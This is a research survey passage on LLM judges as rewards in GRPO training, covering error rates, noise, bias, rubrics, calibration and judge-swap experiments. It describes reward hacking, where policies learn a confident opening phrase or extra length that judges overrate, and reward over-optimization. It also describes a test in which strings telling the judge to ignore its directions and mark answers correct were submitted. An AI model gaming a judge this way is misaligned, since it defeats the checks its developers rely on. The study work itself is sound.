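Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend the analysis to a whole training run. They show that the expected difference in advantage between good and bad responses is (1 − FP − FN) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. When half of the responses are good, this difference is 2 for a perfect judge and about 1.41 for the judge above. The policy improves if 1 − FP − FN is positive, drifts without direction if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programming with artificially corrupted rewards, the outcome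 changed from improvement to decline as 1 − FP − FN crossed zero, as predicted.

They summarize this by saying that noise affects how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome. In practice, the speed can determine the result because training stops after a limited number of steps. In their model, if the judge never rejects a good response, the share of bad responses eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the training time, so halving it requires about 1.4 times as many total steps. If the judge sometimes rejects good responses, halving it requires twice as many. Such errors therefore slow learning most late in training, when few bad responses are left.

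Judges with the same error rates can produce different updates, depending on how the errors are distributed within a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on short Python problems and deliberately inverted some of the test results. In one version, with probability p, they inverted the results for all responses in a group. This reverses every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. In another version they inverted the results for individual responses, which can score a single bad response above the rest, as with response D.

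An 8-billion-parameter policy reached a final score of 0.884 without noise, 0.883 when 10% noise affected whole groups, and 0.863 when it affected individual responses. The comparison is tentative because only two runs used noise on individual responses. Whole-group noise of 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point on average, though the confidence interval includes a loss of almost three. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a prompt came up, so their experiments do not cover a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

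A developer who knows the judge's false positive rate (FP) and false negative rate (FN) could try to correct the scores by computing (score − FP) / (1 − FP − FN). In ordinary GRPO this correction has no effect, because it only shifts and rescales the scores, and normalizing within the group cancels both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected scores without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

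### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

The reassuring result for constant error rates depends on the judge being equally likely to misjudge any failing response. Suppose instead that a judge accepts 90% of satisfactory responses and 5% of ordinary failing ones, but 60% of failing responses that open with a certain confident phrase. The policy currently succeeds 20% of the time:

- Without the phrase, its expected score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.
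- If it doubles its success rate to 40%, the score rises to 0.39.
- If it only adds the phrase, the score rises to 0.66.

Adding the phrase triples the reward without improving any answer, and a policy can probably learn to add it much more easily than it can learn medicine. Yet even for responses with the phrase, FP + FN is only 0.7, so an analysis that assumes constant rates would predict steady improvement. The 60% false positive rate is also realistic. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language model judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began by announcing step-by-step reasoning. When Wang and colleagues trained policies against judges with deliberate biases, the policies learned to exploit them in six of eight runs.

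Cai and colleagues express the problem as an extra term in the update, the covariance between the judge's errors and the direction that makes a response more likely. The term is zero if, among responses of the same true quality, the judge's errors are unrelated to content. If a feature the policy can learn makes the judge more likely to err in a response's favour, the term pushes the policy towards that feature. Using more samples does not remove the term, because it is part of the average update.

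They also tested errors that depend on the format of an answer. The false positive rate was 0.2 throughout, while the false negative rate was 0.05 for standard formats and 0.45 for others, such as decimals. The same answer always got the same verdict, so grading it again would not have helped. The two rates added up to at most 0.65, which should still permit learning if the rates were constant. But the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after.

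With Cai and colleagues' corrections, the model reached 31.2% and 31.9% despite the same errors. These corrections assume constant error rates and don't specifically account for format, so the dependence on format cannot fully explain the decline. Part of the decline may come from how ordinary GRPO normalizes noisy scores.

### Errors among the best responses

A judge's errors do the most harm among the responses it scores highest, and errors elsewhere hardly matter. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the policy that would result from perfectly optimizing the judge's score, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(score / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the factor for a response that scores 1 is about 148 times the factor for one that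 scores 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on the responses that the judge scores highest.

Zhang and colleagues assume that both true quality and the judge's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They derive a formula for the win rate, which is how often the trained policy's response is better than one from the starting model. The table applies it to an accurate judge and to two judges that each rank half of the responses in reverse order:

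| Penalty β | Accurate judge | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 55% |

As the penalty weakens and the policy moves further from its starting point, the judge's mistakes among the worse responses stop mattering. If the judge makes mistakes among the better responses, the win rate first rises and then falls back towards 50% while the judge's scores keep rising, a pattern called reward over-optimization. Zhang and colleagues also find that a judge that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly can lead to a nearly optimal policy.

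The theorem assumes that the judge's score depends only on true quality, so two equally good responses always score the same. This excludes important errors, such as extra credit for length or a confident phrase, which can cause over-optimization in other ways.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone and GPT-4.1-mini grade responses with them. They then checked how often the scores agreed with GPT-4.1's preference between two responses. Agreement was 66.2% for pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model they were about to train, but only 40.3% for pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing because they counted ties as errors, though GRPO can't learn from a tie anyway.

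GPT-4.1 improved the rubrics by comparing the two highest-scoring responses from a pool and adding criteria that separate them. For one patient with serious symptoms, it added a requirement for urgent imaging, which only one of two previously tied responses met. Four rounds with responses from a strong model raised agreement on the better pairs to 49.2%.

In the health experiments, the trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B was 21.7% with the original rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics refined on a more varied pool of strong responses. In longer runs, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained with the refined rubrics declined later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which isolates the effect of refinement but does not show that people would prefer the results. On HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians,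 the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

### Why a judge can become less accurate during training

The drop from 66.2% to 40.3% suggests that the same rubrics and judge can become worse at separating responses within a single run. The policy starts out producing responses like the weaker model's, which the rubrics separate fairly well. If training succeeds, its responses come to resemble the stronger model's, and the rubrics then separate them poorly.

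Noise also matters more as responses become more alike. If the true spread of their scores falls from 0.1 to 0.03 while the judge's noise stays at 0.1, the signal factor drops from 0.71 to 0.29. GRPO scales the advantages back to full size, so the updates do not shrink with the signal.

Finally, the policy moves towards responses that the judge overrates. In the earlier example, suppose that 1% of failing responses contain the confident phrase at the start of training, and the judge accepts about 6% of failing responses. Once 90% contain the phrase, the judge accepts about 55%, and 1 − FP − FN falls from 0.84 to about 0.36, although the judge itself has not changed. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can drift like this, and that their formula then gives only the direction of learning at each moment. Error rates measured before training apply to the responses tested, and the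 policy may soon produce very different ones.

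## Tests of judges on fixed sets of answers

The simplest tests of a judge's noise and bias involve no training. Researchers give the judge a fixed set of responses and compare its scores with its own earlier scores or with those of other judges or human experts.

### Does a judge repeat its own score?

Judges often score the same response differently when they grade it again. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common one for that response. The judge in *ListQA* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, was more consistent. It scored 9,045 factual lists from each of three models five times, and between 86% and 90% of the lists got the same score every time. Each model's average score varied by at most 0.0017. But GRPO uses individual scores, and an average over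 thousands of lists doesn't show the errors in them.

Judges are less consistent when responses are close in quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI judges compare a pair of good responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict. The rate was 23.6% on about half of the questions and 2.9% on the rest. Some of this inconsistency may come from the order of the two responses, which Yagubyan shuffled between repeats.

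The same judges also rated each response separately on a scale of 1 to 10. Repeated ratings of a response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average ratings of the two responses differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If the noise is roughly normal and each response is rated once, the response with the higher average would get the higher rating only about 60–65% of the time.

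One test resembles a GRPO group because it uses many responses from one model to the same problem. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 GPT-5 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of score variance that comes from real differences between responses, was 0.748 for single scores and 0.937 for the average of five. The signal factor from the theory of noise, s / √(s² + e²), is roughly the square root of the ICC, so it would be about 0.86 for single scores and 0.97 for averages. With only 20 solutions, the signal factor for single scores could plausibly be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.93.

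A developer can make a judge more repeatable by setting its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. This cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one of Yagubyan's two judges and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. But it does not make the verdicts more accurate. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested how well three open judges could decide whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 79.4% in a single run with sampling, 79.2% without sampling and 80.6% when the majority of three runs decided. The other two judges showed the same pattern. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts accuracy, but the losses were no larger than the variation between runs, and the gain from majority voting is clearer.

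A judge can also give consistent scores that are wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small judges scored 300 responses from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave 97.3% of the responses the same score in all three passes, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, while the people's scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. The responses came from a version of GPT-2 far weaker than the models developers train today, so the gap may be smaller for other models' responses. Still, grading the same response again can reveal only noise, and a strongly biased judge's scores may contain very little noise.

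### Wording, order and length

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts. In Yagubyan's experiment, a second prompt with the same meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated this effect from ordinary noise. They gave 880 items to 25 judges under two equivalent instructions, using each instruction twice. They then subtracted each judge's agreement between the two instructions from its agreement between repeated uses of the same instruction.

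Rewording reduced agreement on all four of Bellibatlu and colleagues' tasks. The effect was largest when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, at about three times the effect on the next most affected task. The other tasks asked for a yes-or-no answer or a choice between two texts. The number of options does not fully explain the difference, because coherence was still the least stable task after they reduced its five ratings to two classes.

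Developers normally keep the same judge prompt for a whole training run, so its wording adds no noise between steps. The wording does affect which responses get rewarded, and editing the prompt midway changes the reward.

The order in which a prompt lists the possible scores also affects the score a judge gives. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open judges on rubrics with five levels of quality. They rotated the levels so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would therefore choose each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

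On 15% to 41% of prompts, these shifts changed which response scored highest. Averaging scores over a few random orders reduces the problem. For judges that benefited from averaging, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain in agreement with people that ten orders gave. Xu and colleagues also found that when a judge scores several criteria in one call, the order of the criteria affects the scores, which is a reason to use separate calls despite their cost. According to *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), scores also depend on how the prompt labels the score levels and on which reference answer it includes.

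A bias toward length is harder to test because longer answers often contain more of what the rubric asks for. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had language models answer 24 exam questions and grade the answers. For every judge, the typical correlation between length and score within a question was between 0.60 and 0.74. But answers from Claude Sonnet 5 scored almost the same on average as those from GPT-5.6 Luna (0.875 and 0.868 of full marks), although they were 2.3 times as long. Lin concludes that the judges did not reward length itself.

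This comparison is weak evidence at best, because a bonus for length could have made up for weaker content in the longer answers. A better test would be to pad an answer without adding content. A judge could also agree well with human preferences and still reward length, since people chose the longer response about 70% of the time in the human votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used.

### Agreement with human experts

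Experts often disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can agree with them. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 yes-or-no verdicts, which covered responses by 11 models to 250 medical cases, with 30 criteria per case. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which gives satisfied and unsatisfied criteria equal weight and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

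| Comparison | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One group of physicians with the other | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.1 with physicians | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B with physicians | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts, with physicians | 0.826 |

Both untrained judges agreed with the physicians about as well as the two groups agreed with each other, and the small open model did slightly better than GPT-5.1. The trained judge agreed with the physicians more closely. It learned from about 52,000 verdicts by many physicians, so it probably reproduces the typical verdict, which agrees with most physicians better than they agree with each other. Its higher figure therefore does not make it better than a physician.

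GPT-5.1 was also much stricter than the physicians, accepting 36.9% of the criteria while the two groups of physicians accepted 51.0% and 54.3%. This would not affect GRPO if the strictness were uniform, but it would if GPT-5.1 overlooked content that only some of the responses contain.

Agreement varies with the criterion. Haldar and Hockenmaier report it as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among experts who rated summaries, alpha was 0.798 for factual consistency but 0.398 for relevance. When people chose the better of two chatbot conversations, alpha was 0.478 among the people themselves and 0.426 between them and Qwen3-32B.

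A judge can match the level of agreement between experts simply because the experts agree less with each other. In the first four experiments of *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians agreed with each other more than with rankings from rubrics written by OpenAI's o3 model. In the last three, the rubrics' rankings agreed with clinicians at least as much as clinicians agreed with each other. The median rank correlation between the rubrics' rankings and the clinicians' rose only from 0.34–0.44 to 0.42–0.46, while the correlation between clinicians fell from 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.43.

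Judges also agree less with experts when they have to make finer distinctions. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-72B on students' short science answers, with a reference answer and grading guidelines provided. The judge matched the expert label 76% of the time when the choice was correct or incorrect, but only 57% of the time with five categories. Chance agreement is lower with more categories, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. The judge was generally more lenient than the experts and often marked partially correct answers as correct.

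Deng and colleagues then graded each answer ten times and kept only the verdicts on which the runs agreed. With the strictest threshold, they kept 54% of the five-category verdicts, and about 36% of those were still wrong. Most of these errors were therefore not random, so more grading runs would not have removed them.

Such results may not carry over to another judge or task. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tested 81 combinations of model and prompt on 146 assignments from three universities and found that agreement with human markers depended on the model, the prompt and the university. Developers have to check the judge with the prompt and the kind of task they will use in training.

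### When judges agree with each other

Lin's study appears to show that the choice of judge hardly matters. Lin used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, both to answer questions from Taiwanese national exams and to grade the answers, three times each. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. The remaining 4.3% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. Larger, more expensive judges gave almost the same scores as smaller, cheaper ones.

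The judges' rubric consisted of the official answer, if the exam board had published one, and any grading criteria. Lin removed parts of the rubric on twelve of the questions and found that almost all of its effect on agreement between judges came from the official answer. Agreement, measured by the ICC, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. With neither the official answer nor the criteria, it fell to 0.628, scores rose by 0.074 of full marks, and judges that reasoned less moved further from the scores they had agreed on before.

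Many tasks that need a judge have no official answer. The closest examples in Lin's study are the essays. The six models' essays scored within 0.04 of one another, however much guidance the judges had. Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges failed to distinguish between them. Either way, GRPO would magnify such small differences in training.

The 0.2% measures how much more lenient one judge is than another overall. This does not affect the advantages in GRPO, so the small figure is less reassuring than it seems. The 4.3% matters more because it measures disagreements about particular answers, which do affect the advantages. The 95.6% includes differences between questions, whereas GRPO uses only differences between answers to the same question.

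No human marked Lin's answers, so the judges could also have agreed because they made the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared five judges with 5,003 verdicts from nine sets of human judgments and found many such shared mistakes. Two of the judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The other three were fast, inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

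Jev graded everything for $0.063, while the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much when they graded one criterion at a time. Jev was significantly less accurate in only 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in another 4, so a cheap scorer can often replace an ordinary judge.

But the two kinds of judge often made the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's 84 most confident wrong verdicts, all on graded scales. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

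Some of these errors may be defensible. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 came from sets with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed in 62 of those 72. But disagreement among raters does not fully explain the errors on essays by English learners. Individual raters matched the rounded average of the other raters 51.4% of the time on these essays. Jev and the three language models all graded too harshly and matched the human label only 13% to 30% of the time, while the Decider matched it 47.1% of the time.

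A developer who checks a training judge against judges from other companies may therefore miss many of its mistakes. For the same reason, combining judges improves accuracy only a little. When Jev passed its uncertain verdicts to one of the three language models, accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than with the best single judge.

The rubric can also introduce errors that no judge can correct. In *RubricRAG* (2026), scores based on model-written rubrics correlated at only 0.331 to 0.545 with scores based on human-written ones.

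### Are scores comparable across prompts?

A score of 0.7 on one prompt may not represent the same quality as 0.7 on another. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, studied this problem in search, where a judge scores documents by how well they answer a query. The judge compared ten documents at a time for the same query, and a statistical model turned these comparisons into a raw score for each document. These scores rank the documents within a query but have no common zero or unit across queries.

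To create a common scale, Schmidt and colleagues had the judge check every document against the same five yes-or-no criteria, from "on the right topic" to "treats the topic in depth". They then fitted a scale and an offset for each query:

calibrated score = scale × raw score + offset

They chose these values so that a given calibrated score implies the same probability of satisfying each criterion on every query. The scale varied about threefold, from 0.86 to 2.72, across the middle 90% of queries in one collection. A one-point gap in raw scores could therefore represent a small difference on one query and a large one on another.

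A check against grades from 46 people compared the average score and average human grade for each query. The correlation between these averages rose from 0.538 with raw scores to 0.795 with calibrated scores. Calibration did not change the order of documents within each query.

This calibration would change nothing within a GRPO group, because normalizing the scores cancels both the scale and the offset. If the developer instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, or does not divide at all, prompts with a larger scale get larger updates.

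The differences matter more when a developer pools stored scores from many prompts. If the developer keeps every response above a fixed score, too many will come from prompts on which the judge scores generously. If the developer requires a minimum score gap between the better and worse response in a DPO pair, the pairs will come disproportionately from prompts on which the judge spreads its scores widely. A reward model trained on the pooled scores may learn both distortions as if they were differences in quality.

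The low figure of 0.538 probably overstates the problem for ordinary judge scores. Schmidt and colleagues' raw scores come from comparisons within a query, so they cannot share a scale across queries. A rating from 1 to 10 or a rubric score at least has fixed endpoints.

Rubric scores still depend on the mix of criteria. In *ClinConsensus*, models satisfied 60.2% of the general criteria that recur across cases, such as those on communication and safety disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those specific to a case. Responses of the same quality therefore tend to score higher on a rubric with a larger share of general criteria. Case-specific criteria also make calibration harder, because it relies on criteria that all prompts share.

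### Responses that no policy has optimized

All these tests used responses written without regard to the judge. Deng and colleagues came closest to an attack when they replaced students' answers with fixed strings, such as an instruction to ignore the directions and grade the answer as correct. The judge rejected more than 90% of them, but the researchers did not revise the strings after seeing its verdicts.

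Training, by contrast, keeps changing the responses based on their scores, so the policy can learn to exploit a flaw in the judge that hardly shows on a fixed test set, like the confident phrase in the earlier example. A judge's accuracy on fixed answers therefore may not predict how well a policy trained on its scores performs.

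## Training experiments in which only the judge changes

To measure how much the judge affects training, researchers train the same policy several times and change only the judge or its instructions. Differences between the trained policies then come from that change or from chance, which is a serious possibility because in many of these experiments researchers trained only one policy per judge.

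### Ratings, reference answers and rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge and varied its input. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The judge always returned a single rating from 1 to 10.

| What the judge received besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
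| A model-written rubric, written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, written with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the gain over plain ratings seems to come from fixing specific criteria before grading, rather than from a stronger model passing its knowledge to the judge through the rubrics. In further runs, the policy scored 32.7% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics itself, without reference answers, and 31.9% when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote them.

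But HealthBench also scores responses against rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader there too, so the test resembled the way policies trained on rubric scores had been graded in training. Gunjal and colleagues also tested policies on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Rubric scoring improved on plain ratings by at most 7% in relative terms on GPQA Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

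They then varied the judge's size, using a set of medical prompts with model-written rubrics:

| Judge | Policy score with rubrics | Policy score with plain ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7% | 22.0% |

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help small judges most and make results more consistent across judges. The evidence for consistency is weak. Scores varied by 2.9 points across judges with rubrics and 3.4 points without them, and excluding the 7-billion-parameter judge would reduce the range without rubrics to 0.5 points. With rubrics, training with the smallest judge also produced a better policy than training with either of the two larger Qwen judges.

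### Five judges with the same rubrics

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges, using the medical prompts and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each judge read the whole rubric and returned one rating. Training was short, with 100 steps of eight prompts and eight responses per prompt.

| Training judge | HealthBench score | Average length (characters) | Responses of at least 4,000 characters |
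|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | 1,610 | 4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 3,016 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | 4,742 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 4,260 | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 3,869 | 43% |

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved about twice as much as the one trained with Gemini. Responses also became much longer, so the ranking depends on the token limit. The scores in the table come from a test that allowed up to 8,192 tokens per response. On a sample of 1,000 prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the GPT-OSS policy scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, and the Gemini policy scored higher than the GPT-4o-mini policy, 0.310 to 0.296.

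Much of the extra length was unnecessary. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini, the average response shrank to 1,815 characters, and the score on the same sample rose to 0.314.

GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench in this experiment, so the policy trained with it may have learned that model's preferences. To check, Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, grade the same responses. The score of the GPT-4o-mini policy fell from 33.9% to 30.8%, and that of a policy trained with the larger GPT-4o fell from 33.5% to 28.5%. The policy trained with DeepSeek fell only from 33.8% to 33.2%, which moved it from a tie with the GPT-4o-mini policy to a clear lead. Rao and Callison-Burch also used the same model for training and evaluation, and their gain also shrank under a second judge.

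A judge that works well in one field may not work well in another. Among the five policies trained on science prompts, the one trained with DeepSeek as the judge had the lowest GPQA Diamond score, 34.5%, while the best scored 40.6%. These figures average five training runs per judge, but the test used only half of the questions, so each question was worth about one percentage point. When Liu and colleagues tested one policy per judge on all 198 questions, with the answer options in ten different orders, scores ranged only from 36.1% to 38.4%. The model scored 37.0% before this training.

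### Combining two judges

Liu and colleagues also trained policies on the combined ratings of two judges. Their method works as follows:

1. Each judge rates the response from 1 to 5. As in the direct method of Lee and colleagues, the software averages the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each. The result is the expected rating.
2. It computes the variance of the rating under the same probabilities and converts it into a confidence: confidence = 1 / (1 + variance). A judge that is certain of its rating has a confidence of 1. A judge split evenly between 1 and 5 has a confidence of 0.2.
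3. The reward is the average of the two expected ratings, weighted by confidence and divided by 5.
4. If the two expected ratings differ by more than a threshold, the software replaces the reward with the average of the group's remaining responses. The advantage is then zero, so the response does not affect the update. The threshold for medicine was 1.2 points.

Suppose one judge gives a 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, its variance 0.09 and its confidence 0.92. The other gives 50% each to 2 and 4, so its expected rating is 3, its variance 1 and its confidence 0.5. The average weighted by confidence is about 3.71, so the reward is 0.74, compared with 0.71 if both judges counted equally. The expected ratings differ by 1.1 points, so the response stays in the update.

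| Judges | Method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, with dropping | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Whole-number ratings, with dropping | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting, with dropping | 0.364 |

Plain averaging did worse than DeepSeek alone, while the full method beat each judge used alone. It still led when GLM-5.3-Flash graded the responses, scoring 35.5% against 33.2% for DeepSeek alone. On GPQA Diamond, its lead over the best single judge, 41.2% to 40.6%, was not statistically significant.

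Liu and colleagues credit most of the gain to dropping responses on which the judges disagree, but their other runs make this doubtful. They trained policies with several thresholds for Gemini and DeepSeek and tested them on the sample of 1,000 prompts:

| Share of responses dropped | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
| 9% | 0.301 |
| 14% | 0.251 |

It is hard to see why dropping 2% of responses would lower the score by four points while dropping 5% would raise it by almost two. More likely, scores vary considerably between training runs, in which case choosing the best threshold partly means choosing a run that scored well by chance. For the other pair of judges, Liu and colleagues chose the threshold on half of the HealthBench prompts, and the policy scored 0.362 on the other half. This shows that the policy's score carries over to new prompts, but not that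 another training run would produce an equally good policy.

In another run, GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward, and DeepSeek helped decide which responses to drop. The score was 34.2%, compared with 33.9% without dropping any.

The filter also drops responses when the judges differ only in strictness. In later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, it dropped about a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of them. If one judge rates every response 1.5 points higher than the other, the filter drops them all, although both judges would produce the same advantages.

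Some disagreements revealed real errors. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer no, but the response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini still gave it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96.

### Changing how the judge answers

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the judge and rubric fixed and changed the form of the judge's answer. In their standard setup, the judge graded one criterion per call, writing a short critique and then answering true or false. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with each of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. With two test sets each for medicine and science, this gave 16 comparisons for each change.

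They measured the accuracy of the verdicts separately, on responses collected during training, using the combined verdicts of three stronger models as the correct answers.

| Change | Effect on trained policies | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons | Higher in 3 of 4 settings with the small judge, lower in all 4 with GPT-OSS-20B |
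| Verdict before critique | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 settings |
| All criteria in one call | Better in 6 of 16 | Lower in 7 of 8 settings |

Ten wins out of 16 could easily be chance. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is more interesting because finer ratings lowered its measured accuracy but still led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The two accuracy figures are not fully comparable, though, because a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating gets partial credit for being close to the stronger models' average.

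Zhang and colleagues suggest that finer ratings help because fewer responses receive the same reward, so GRPO has more differences to learn from. But in one of their comparisons, fewer ties did not lead to a better policy. GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false verdicts during medical training of Qwen3-1.7B. When it gave them without a critique, all responses had the same reward in 38.8% of groups, compared with 6.2% when it wrote a critique first. The two policies scored almost the same on HealthBench, 0.262 and 0.261.

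The order of critique and verdict mattered mainly for the small judge. On one science test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 0.302 with the critique first and 0.346 with the verdict first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it in its verdict.

A language model writes from beginning to end, so a critique written after the verdict cannot change it. Leaving out the critique altogether gave 0.340, so most of the gain on this test came from not writing the critique first. The request for a later explanation may still influence the verdict, because it is in the prompt. A developer could probably keep that request and stop the judge after the verdict, which would avoid generating most of the text.

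Grading all criteria in one call made the small judge more lenient, especially towards criteria in the first part and middle of the list. For Qwen3-1.7B in science, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. Averaged over the eight comparisons for each judge, policies lost 1.2 points with the small judge and 0.4 points with GPT-OSS-20B. Rubrics in these training sets average about 7.5 criteria, so a developer with a capable judge can avoid most of the calls with little loss in quality. A run with a 7-billion-parameter policy and judge also showed no consistent loss, as grading all criteria in one call was better on two of four test sets.

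### Accurate judges that trained worse policies

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer gap between a judge's accuracy and its usefulness in training. Most of their judges were probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of an unchanged language model and estimate the probability that a response satisfies a criterion. They trained the probes to predict GPT-4o's verdicts, then used them as judges to train Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions.

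| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses (macro-F1) | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe on Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The untrained policy scored 0.232. The most accurate probe trained the worst policy. Xie and colleagues suggest this may be because the larger probes more often gave rewards at the extreme of the scale, which left GRPO with smaller reward differences within each group. Macro-F1 would not show this, because it measures only whether each verdict falls on the correct side of a threshold.

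The comparison between the probes and the judge that writes its verdicts is less fair, because GPT-4o graded the final policies and only the probes had been trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. The best probe cut total judging time from 25.0 hours to 2.3, but the whole run shortened only from 11.2 hours to 8.9 because many judge calls ran in parallel.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also found that a judge's agreement with a stronger model on fixed responses poorly predicted how useful the judge was in training.

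### Why the judge mattered less in *QUBRIC*

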